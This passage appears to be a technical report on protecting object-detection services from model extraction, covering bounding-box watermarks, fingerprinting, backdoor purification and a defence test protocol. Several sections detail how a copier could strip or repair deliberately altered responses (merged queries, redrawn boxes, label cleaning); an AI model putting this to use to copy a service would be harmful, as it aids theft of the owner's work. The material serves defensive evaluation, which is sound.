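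The result on traffic signs is probably weaker because the service altered so few boxes. At the 2% setting, the copies were trained on 20 altered boxes, compared with 110 on Pascal VOC, according to the 2024 preprint by Koda and Morikawa. A copier who sends 10,000 street scenes with ten objects each would receive perhaps 2,000 altered boxes at that setting, which should make the watermark easier to learn.

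The objects also have to be recognisable as a group. When 1% of the objects in Pascal VOC served as triggers, they were coarse crops with little detail, and enlarging their boxes hardly worked. At 2%, the group consisted of compact cars. A compact group also did better than one built around randomly chosen objects. When the boxes of 3% of objects were enlarged by 5%, the random group reached 94.2% on Pascal VOC and 81.44% on traffic signs, while the compact group reached 100% and 90.89%. Both reached 100% on COCO minitrain.

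Copies trained on the altered responses were about as accurate as copies trained on unaltered ones, with average mAP50 differing by at most 0.004 in all 54 configurations. mAP50 does not penalize slightly loose boxes, because even a box enlarged by 20% meets its IoU threshold of 0.5. But at most about 3% of boxes were altered, so a stricter metric could not have fallen far either.

### Copies that stand out without a watermark

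The "No change" row shows copies trained on unaltered responses. Its values range from 6.78% to 86.44%, but they would be near 50% if the score measured only the watermark. On Pascal VOC at 2%, an unwatermarked copy outscored an independent model in only 70 of 900 pairs.

This is probably because a copy learns to draw boxes as the target does, while an independent model learns from boxes drawn by human annotators. If the target draws slightly tighter boxes around compact cars than people do, its copies will too, and they will score lower than independent models. The watermark first has to overcome this difference. On traffic signs at 1%, a 5% enlargement raised the AUROC only from 12.11% to 20.11%, so copies still tended to score lower than independent models.

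The difference can also make the watermark look more effective than it is. On traffic signs at 1%, shrinking boxes by 5% gave 94.11%, although the copies had only nine altered boxes in their training data. Unwatermarked copies already tended to draw small boxes around these objects, so a test for small boxes would have reached roughly 88% without any alteration. On COCO minitrain at 3%, unwatermarked copies tended to draw large boxes instead and reached 86.44% in the test for large boxes.

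The preprint contains a clearer case, using CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset, instead of the published paper's COCO minitrain. With 5% of objects altered, unwatermarked copies reached 87.11%, and enlarging the boxes by 5% raised this only to 96.44%. With 1% altered, enlargement did not help. The trigger objects were people and riders in the dark, barely visible even to a human. After a 20% enlargement, which increases a box's area by 44%, the typical area ratio for trigger objects rose only from 1.060 to 1.093, so these copies had evidently learned a small part of the enlargement.

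An owner should therefore train several unwatermarked copies before choosing the trigger objects, and compare the watermark's result with theirs instead of with 50%.

### Other detector designs and unrelated images

In the main tests, the target and the copies used a larger and a smaller version of YOLOv8. Koda and Morikawa also trained copies of two quite different designs, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, after enlarging the boxes around 2% of objects by 20%. The AUROC was 100% in every case except for Faster R-CNN on traffic signs, where it was 92.89%. Those copies were also worse detectors, with an mAP50 of 0.698 compared with 0.825 for YOLO. Koda and Morikawa expect more capable copies to learn the watermark more faithfully, along with everything else in the responses. If so, the watermark would work best on the most capable copies, which threaten the owner most.

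They then copied the Pascal VOC detector with images from COCO minitrain, enlarging boxes by 10%. The share of objects altered was lower than intended, because trigger objects were less common in the copier's images:

| Intended share | Actual share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 0.63% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.72% | 100% |

The first two rows have almost the same actual share but opposite results, so the choice of group evidently mattered more than the number of altered boxes. The 1% group was the same hard-to-recognise one that had failed before.

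If the copier's images contain no trigger objects, the service alters nothing and the copy has no watermark. A copy of only part of a detector could also lack the watermark, because a copier who wants to detect pedestrians and discards all other labels will discard the enlarged cars too. The owner could mark a separate group in each valuable class, but Koda and Morikawa tested only one group at a time. For copiers with unrelated images, they suggest always altering a fixed share of the detections. Attacks with generated images remain untested, although a generator of ordinary street scenes would probably produce some compact cars.

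### Attempts to remove the watermark

A copier who suspects a watermark can try to remove it after training. Koda and Morikawa tried three methods on copies whose service had enlarged boxes by 20%:

- Pruning sets the network's smallest weights to zero, in the hope that the hidden habit depends on them.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on images with accurate boxes, a tenth of the copier's collection.
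- Neural attention distillation trains the copy's internal layers to resemble those of the fine-tuned version.

They found it difficult to remove the watermark with any of these methods without making the copy a worse detector. But the tests used the strongest enlargement, so it is unclear whether the less noticeable 5% watermark would last as well. For traffic signs, the 77 fine-tuning images also contained no trigger objects, so the copier had no direct evidence that the boxes for those objects were wrong.

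The adaptive copier in their last test corrects the responses before training. Koda and Morikawa did not build a tool for finding altered boxes. They assumed that the copier had one that found 80% of them, and they restored the original boxes for that share. With 3% of objects altered, the AUROC fell as follows:

| Dataset | No watermark | 5% larger | 5%, corrected | 10% larger | 10%, corrected | 20% larger | 20%, corrected |
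|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 30.56 | 100 | 72.11 | 100 | 86.33 | 100 | 95.22 |
| Traffic signs | 38.11 | 90.89 | 41.11 | 99.89 | 59.00 | 100 | 62.44 |
| COCO minitrain | 86.44 | 100 | 99.56 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On traffic signs, only about five of the 26 altered boxes would have remained, and the 5% watermark almost disappeared. On Pascal VOC, about 35 of 173 remained, which was enough to leave a weaker watermark. Unwatermarked copies already scored high on COCO minitrain, so the result there is less impressive than it looks.

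Koda and Morikawa consider 80% a generous assumption because unaltered boxes also contain errors, which makes the deliberate ones hard for a copier to identify. But the copier does not need to identify them if a method can redraw every box more accurately.

### Whether backdoor removal for detectors would help the copier

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against malicious backdoors that cleans the images a detector receives and leaves the detector unchanged. The defense makes 45 damaged versions of each image, with blur, noise, artificial snow and other faults, and repairs them with an image generator. It then runs the detector on all of them and keeps only objects that appear consistently. A patch that triggers a backdoor tends to stop working in many of the versions, while real objects remain detectable. For one backdoor that made a YOLO detector misclassify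 objects in COCO images, the success rate fell from 94.6% to 1.5%.

ODPure would probably not remove a bounding-box watermark. The trigger is the compact car itself, and the repair step is meant to preserve real objects. If the detector draws the car's box too large in most of the 45 versions, the enlarged boxes match and pass the consistency check. Zeng and colleagues tested backdoors that made the detector misclassify objects, miss them or report ones that weren't there, but none that resized boxes. ODPure was also less effective when the trigger was a sticker of a real object, a Poké Ball. The same kind of attack then still succeeded 31.1% of the time.

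The cleaning is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. A copier who offers the copy as a public service doesn't know which images come from the owner, so they would have to clean every image customers send.

### The dispute over whether watermarks reach copies

Li and colleagues write that neither watermarks nor fingerprints are effective against their MEAOD attack. A fingerprint identifies a copy by peculiarities the target already has, without altering any responses. They reason, without testing it, that the copy cannot learn enough about details such as the target's decision boundary (the border between one class and another) because it is trained on real images with an ordinary loss.

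Koda and Morikawa's copies also learned from real photographs with an ordinary loss, and most of the copies acquired the watermark. Li and colleagues' argument may hold for a watermark inside the target that barely shows in its normal responses, but it does not hold for one in the boxes, because the copier uses those boxes as training labels. Nobody seems to have tested this watermark against MEAOD, but MEAOD has no step that would obviously remove it. MEAOD discards detections with low scores, which the watermark leaves unchanged, and its repair step adds missing objects.

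The claim has more support for fingerprints. *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) slightly modifies groups of images so that the owner's model reports the same classes for every image in a group, while unrelated models report different ones. When the stolen detectors were fine-tuned copies of the original, the method distinguished them from independent detectors with an AUROC of 82% to 100% on three datasets. When they had instead been trained on the original's output through distillation, the test closest to model extraction, the AUROC was 52%, 64% and 79%. Geng and colleagues describe distillation as an open problem.

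*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence, from image classifiers, that altered responses can carry a watermark. It replaces a classifier's last layer with one that returns slightly altered probabilities. It trains this layer against a simulated copy, so that real copies learn to assign a chosen class to any image with a certain small patch. In tests with five extraction attacks on four datasets, the patch triggered the chosen class on 57% to 92% of images. It also worked on copies trained only on the classifier's top label for each image.

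HoneypotNet cannot be applied directly to a detector, because a detector's response has no class probabilities to alter. Besides identifying copies, it lets the owner use the patch to make a copy fail on purpose. Anyone else who learned the patch could do the same to the copy's users. A watermark that enlarges the box around a compact car carries no comparable risk.

### From a score to an accusation

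An AUROC of 100% means that some threshold would have separated the 30 copies from the 30 independent models. An owner testing a single suspected copy can't determine that threshold from the AUROC. If the suspected copy scores 1.04, the owner needs to know how often an independent model would score that high.

Other work on proving ownership sets explicit thresholds. HoneypotNet gives 10% as an example of the success rate above which an owner would call a classifier a copy. Unprotected copies in its tests reached at most 2%. *DeepTracer* (2025) set a 20% threshold for its watermark after tests on many classifiers with and without it. *FIT-Print* (2025) derives its threshold from the highest false-alarm probability the owner will accept. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which covers image generators, measures reliability mainly by the share of true cases detected at a fixed, low false-positive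 rate.

A detector's owner could train independent models and set the threshold above their highest score. But if 30 such models produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 models.

Those models would also have to be as varied as real competitors. Koda and Morikawa's independent models shared one design and one set of training labels. Another company's annotators might include the wing mirrors when they draw boxes around cars, and its independently trained detector could then score high on compact cars. To guard against this, the owner could calculate the same score for many other groups of similar objects, including other kinds of car, though this check is also untested. A copy should score unusually high only on the trigger group, while a competitor's model trained on boxes drawn differently would probably do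 so on several groups.

*LiteGuard* (2026) notes that a false accusation can lead to needless legal proceedings and damage a company's reputation, and recommends treating a match as a reason for further tests or an independent review. For a detector, further evidence could include account records showing that the suspect's company sent thousands of varied images.

The owner must also be able to query the suspected copy. Koda and Morikawa assume that the copier offers it as a public service, because this would harm the owner most. On Pascal VOC at the 2% setting, the test took only 279 images. For traffic signs, they used all 3,298 training images, because very few showed trigger objects and other objects together. The copier could add random jitter to the copy's boxes, but the errors would largely cancel out in the average. If each edge moved with a standard deviation of 5%, the average area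 ratio of 311 trigger objects would be off by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Copies that are not offered publicly are harder to test. If the copier sells cameras with the copy inside, the owner can buy one and point it at compact cars. If the copier uses the copy only in its own factory, the owner may never learn that it exists.

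## Testing the defence against a copier who repairs the responses

Apart from the tests of OSD and the watermark, there is little direct evidence of how well altering a detector's responses works against a copier who adapts. A service should therefore run its own tests, assuming that the copier knows the defence method but not the secret values that determine each alteration.

A defence has failed if the best copy trained on altered responses is about as good as the best copy trained on unaltered ones. The copier must be allowed to repair the responses in both cases, because repairs also correct the target detector's own mistakes. Suppose a copy reaches an mAP50 of 0.50 from unaltered responses and 0.47 from altered ones, and a repair raises these scores to 0.53 and 0.51. Repairing the altered responses gives a better copy than using unaltered responses without repair, but the defence still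 lowers the copier's best score from 0.53 to 0.51.

### Repeated queries

If the service makes a new random choice for every request, the copier can send each image several times and merge the responses. When the service drops each object with probability 0.3, two queries leave 9% of objects missing and three leave 2.7%. Averaging the boxes from four queries halves the error from jitter. If the service swaps labels at random, a label that appears in two of three responses is nearly always right.

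Adding false boxes means that a copier who merges responses needs more queries. Keeping only objects that appear in at least two responses removes most random false boxes, but with three queries this rule misses 22% of the real objects. Reducing that to 3% takes five queries.

Repeating queries also leaves fewer for new images. With 10,000 queries and three per image, the copier gets labels for only 3,333 images. Random omissions do little harm in training, so 10,000 different images with some objects unlabelled may well be more useful than 3,333 with repaired labels. The service should compare the two strategies at the same total number of queries.

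Fixing the alteration for each image prevents this repair. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do this for a classifier watermark that changes a small share of labels. The service hashes the image with a secret key to get a 256-bit number that looks random but is always the same for the same image. To alter a share r of responses, it alters a response when the first 128 bits, read as a number, are below r × 2¹²⁸, and it uses the other 128 bits to choose the alteration. A detection service could hash the image together with each object's place in the list.

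An exact repeat then returns the same errors, so the copier learns nothing from it. The key has to be the same for all customers, or a copier with two accounts could compare the responses each receives. If a service alters responses only for suspicious accounts, a copier could make this comparison whatever key the service uses, because a new account would still receive the unaltered response.

### Slightly changed images

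Changing a single pixel changes the hash, which leads to a new random choice. The copier can brighten the photograph slightly, trim a few pixels from one side, or mirror it and then mirror the boxes back. *DAWN* acknowledges the problem. A copier who receives different answers for two nearly identical images can discard both.

Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a simplified description of the image instead of its pixels. The service takes, say, 100 values from a middle layer of its own network and records only whether each is above or below its median for the training images. Small changes to the image should leave this 100-bit code the same. But the hash changes if any bit does. If a small change to the image flips each bit independently with a probability of 1%, all 100 bits stay the same in 37% of cases.

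This is even harder with detectors, because the copier can cut a photograph into overlapping pieces that show the same car against different backgrounds. Choosing by the kind of object, as the bounding-box watermark does, would solve this problem, but honest customers would then receive the error for every object of that kind.

Averaging a classifier's responses over changed versions of an input is an established attack. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes it as a way to suppress deliberate changes to a model's output. The evidence for detectors is indirect, because it comes from labels that nobody had deliberately altered. In *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs Using Per-Object Co-Teaching* (2025), Bhaskar, Bhattacharya and colleagues labelled street scenes with OWLv2, an open model that finds objects by name, and trained a small detector on the labels. Merging OWLv2's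 labels from several transformed versions of each image raised the small detector's mAP50 on KITTI from 0.311 to 0.372.

### Adding missing objects

MEAOD repairs responses without further queries. After applying its class-specific confidence thresholds, it looks for missing objects by running the copy on the same image at several sizes. For each object o that the copy finds, it computes

C(o) = minᵢ maxⱼ IoU(o, oᵢⱼ)

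where oᵢⱼ is the j-th box that the copy draws at size i. In words, MEAOD finds the best-matching box at each size and takes the worst of these matches. If the best IoU is 0.90 at half size and 0.75 at double size, C is 0.75. If the copy finds nothing there at one of the sizes, C is 0. Objects with a C above a set threshold become additional training labels.

Li and colleagues measured the effect on mAP50 with and without the extra web images for rare classes:

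| Query images | COCO, no updating | COCO, updating | nuImages, no updating | nuImages, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by uncertainty | 0.428 | 0.430 | 0.529 | 0.552 |
| The same, plus web images | 0.428 | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.579 |

The gains range from 0.002 to 0.029 with no obvious pattern. Each setting has only one value, so chance may account for part of the spread. These responses contained only the target's own mistakes. Deliberate random omissions would give the method more to repair, because a copy trained with 30% of cars hidden should still recognise most cars. The method can't restore a kind of object that the service always hides, because the copy never learns to find it at any size.

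### Finding faulty labels

Other methods search the whole set of labels for mistakes. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the faulty labels and compares its predictions with them. A confident prediction without a label suggests that the labels missed an object, and a label without a prediction suggests an invented one. If a prediction and a label overlap but differ in class, the method changes the label's class. If the classes agree but the IoU is below 0.5, it replaces the label's box.

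The researchers added errors to four sets of weed photographs. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages of errors that the method recognised across the four sets.

| Error | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 92–95 | 89–93 | 85–90 |
| Invented boxes | 89–93 | 86–90 | 82–87 |
| Wrong classes | 82–86 | 78–83 | 74–81 |
| Misplaced boxes | 75–80 | 71–77 | 67–72 |

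At 10% noise, detectors trained on the faulty labels had an mAP50 of 0.592 to 0.607. Correcting the labels raised this to 0.640 to 0.658, while training on labels checked by people gave 0.678 to 0.696. Correction recovered slightly more than half of the loss on each set.

A service could exploit the repair method's thresholds. Enlarging a perfect box by 20% in width and height gives an IoU of 0.69 with the original, so the method would not treat the change as an error. The method also adds a missing object only if the detector's score is above 0.9, and training with 20% of objects hidden tends to lower scores to about 0.8. A copier who knew this would lower the score threshold.

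In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) search for errors without training a detector. They crop out each labelled object, find the ten most similar crops, and flag the object's label if it disagrees with the labels of those crops. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect search. On Pascal VOC, F1 was about 0.95 when 40% of labels were swapped at random. It fell to about 0.6 when each swapped label was replaced with the next class on the list, largely because more people were mislabelled as potted plants than there were real potted plants. Misplaced boxes were much harder to find than wrong classes, even when they overlapped the originals by only 40%.

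Rare errors are also hard to find. On a cleaned version of Pascal VOC with 43,294 boxes, the search flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 boxes, depending on which network compared the crops. All five networks together had found only 63 real errors. If a service altered 1% of the labels, the copier would have to find about 430 of them among thousands of false alarms. However, a copier with plenty of data could delete every suspicious box, since losing a tenth of the boxes does little harm.

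### Redrawing the boxes

A copier can also redraw every box instead of searching for the faulty ones. *FMG-Det* gives each box, and separately its centre point, to the segmentation model SAM, which proposes outlines of the object. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well each outlined region matches the class name. The method averages this score with SAM's own and draws a tight box around the outline with the highest average, but keeps the old box if the new one hardly overlaps it. During training, a small network then computes a mixture of the old and new boxes for each object.

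The researchers shifted and resized the boxes in Pascal VOC by random amounts up to the stated noise level. The mAP values were:

| Noise level | Ordinary training | Redrawn boxes only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| 20% | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| 40% | 0.443 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.193 | 0.552 | 0.626 |
| 80% | 0.135 | 0.465 | 0.502 |

The method helps most at noise levels that no paying customer would accept. At 20% noise, ordinary training lost little accuracy, and the full method recovered about a quarter of that loss. On COCO at 40% noise, it raised mAP from 0.085 to 0.269. Redrawing took about 2.5 seconds per COCO image on one graphics card, or about seven hours for 10,000 images.

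Redrawing could also remove a bounding-box watermark, because SAM looks for the object's edge even if the box is 5% too large. Redrawing clean labels lowered mAP by 0.023, a loss some copiers would accept. There seems to be no published test of this, so a service that relies on the watermark should run its own.

Zhou and colleagues' smooth bounding box method, which also accepts slightly larger and smaller versions of each label, had less effect in their tests on ordinary annotations. With YOLO11n and separate corrections for five size ranges, mAP50:95 rose from 0.619 to 0.629 on Pascal VOC and from 0.399 to 0.400 on COCO. A badly chosen correction made the detector worse than using no correction. Trying nine values for each size range in turn takes 45 training runs, so a copier facing a uniform enlargement would do better to measure the enlargement factor using accurate boxes and divide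 by it.

Sun and colleagues' training method for tiny objects gives less weight to boxes the detector is uncertain about. It improved accuracy on three datasets, so a service that jitters small boxes should test its defence against this method.

### Ignoring suspicious labels during training

In per-object co-teaching, two networks with different random starting values train side by side. For each batch of images, each network compares every object's labelled box and class with its own predictions, then passes only the best-matching objects to the other network to learn from. Bhaskar and colleagues raised the share of objects discarded from 0 to 20% over the first half of training. The method removes bad labels but does not add missing ones.

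They tested it on the OWLv2 labels, with these mAP50 values:

| Dataset | OWLv2 labels, ordinary training | OWLv2 labels, co-teaching | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.311 | 0.466 | 0.903 |
| ACDC (bad weather) | 0.201 | 0.273 | 0.296 |
| BDD100K | 0.321 | 0.432 | 0.519 |

Co-teaching ran for 300 passes through the data and ordinary training for 200, so longer training may explain some of the gain. Accurate labels helped even more. Replacing 10% of KITTI's OWLv2 labels with true ones raised the result from 0.466 to 0.580, and replacing 25% raised it to 0.778. A service should assume that a serious copier will label at least a few hundred images by hand.

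### Alterations ranked by ease of repair

The table lists the alterations from easiest to hardest to repair. No study has compared all of these repairs on altered responses, so the order is a judgement based on the tests above and the earlier noise studies.

| Alteration | Repair | What the copier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded or rescaled scores | Choose a new threshold | A few labelled images, or none |
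| Uniform enlargement or shift | Measure the average error and reverse it | About 100 accurate boxes |
| Random false boxes | Delete labels that the copy does not predict | Nothing more |
| Random omissions | Add objects that the copy finds at several sizes | Nothing more |
| Random class swaps | Compare each object with similar ones | A general image network |
| Jitter, or enlarging one group of objects | Redraw all boxes | A segmentation model that suits the images |
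| Frequent swaps between two similar classes | Relabel both classes | A classifier or expert who can tell them apart |
| Broader categories, or a class that is always hidden | Label the class from scratch | Another source of labels |

Jitter ranks lower than its detection rates suggest because the copier can redraw boxes or let the errors average out without finding them. The last two rows depend on whether the copier has another model that recognises the classes.

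### When open models can supply the labels

For common objects, that other model is free. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) trains ordinary small detectors without human labels, using open models that find objects from a text description. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) uses an open detector to draw the boxes and applies a limited number of human judgements to similar objects, at an estimated cost far below that of fully manual annotation.

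When trained on OWLv2's labels with co-teaching, the small detector reached 92% of the mAP50 it achieved with true labels on ACDC and 83% on BDD100K, but only 52% on KITTI. MEAOD's copies reached 65% to 85% of their targets' performance. The comparison is rough because the datasets and reference models differ, but for cars and pedestrians, the service's responses may save a copier little more than the work of cleaning up an open model's labels.

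The availability of an open model limits what any alteration can achieve. Once the responses are worse than the open model's labels, the copier will switch to that model, and any further alteration harms only users. The copier can also combine the responses with the open model's labels.

Open models would help a copier less with specialised detectors. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov et al., 2025) tested open models on 100 datasets of unusual objects and images. Without examples to learn from, models such as Grounding DINO and Qwen2.5-VL were less than 2% accurate on difficult medical images. Newer models are probably more accurate, but a copier would still need the service for classes that only its owner has defined or that take an expert to recognise, such as a manufacturer's own defect types, findings in medical scans, or objects in images from unusual sensors.

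Repairs are also weaker there. *FMG-Det* warns that redrawing may fail on medical images if SAM's outlines are poor, though a version of SAM trained for medicine could help. According to *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026), label errors that remain after noise-tolerant training still limit accuracy in medical images, and automatic correction has difficulty matching expert labels. But the customers of such detectors, including hospitals and factories, are often the least able to tolerate altered responses.

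### A short test protocol

1. Before testing, set the largest loss of precision and recall that users may suffer at their own thresholds, and the smallest loss of mAP that would make copying less worthwhile.
2. Collect altered and unaltered responses to the same images, and a set of test images with true labels. Use at least two query budgets.
3. Train a modern detector on both sets of responses, first without repairs and then with each of these: new thresholds and box sizes estimated from 100 accurate labels; merged responses to slightly changed images, within the same total budget; scale-based updating; redrawn boxes; confident learning; co-teaching; and a mixture with accurate labels and an open model's labels.
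4. Combine the repairs that worked best, then repeat the best setting for each set of responses five times with new random starting values.
5. Train one more detector on the open model's labels alone.

Without the combinations, the third step takes 16 training runs for each budget. MEAOD's copy took 28 hours to train on two graphics cards. At that rate, the 16 runs would take about 19 days, so a service may want to begin with a smaller detector. The fourth step repeats runs to check that the best repair didn't come first by luck. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, five runs on each side can reliably show only differences above about 0.006.

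The defence passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- Users' losses stay within the limits from the first step, including for small objects and rare classes.
- At every budget, the best copy from altered responses is worse than the best copy from unaltered ones, by at least the chosen margin and by more than chance can explain.
- The detector trained on the open model's labels is clearly worse than the best copy from unaltered responses. Otherwise there is nothing for the alteration to protect.
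- If the alteration is a watermark, it may leave the copy's accuracy unchanged, but the owner must still be able to recognise the copy after every repair, at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance.
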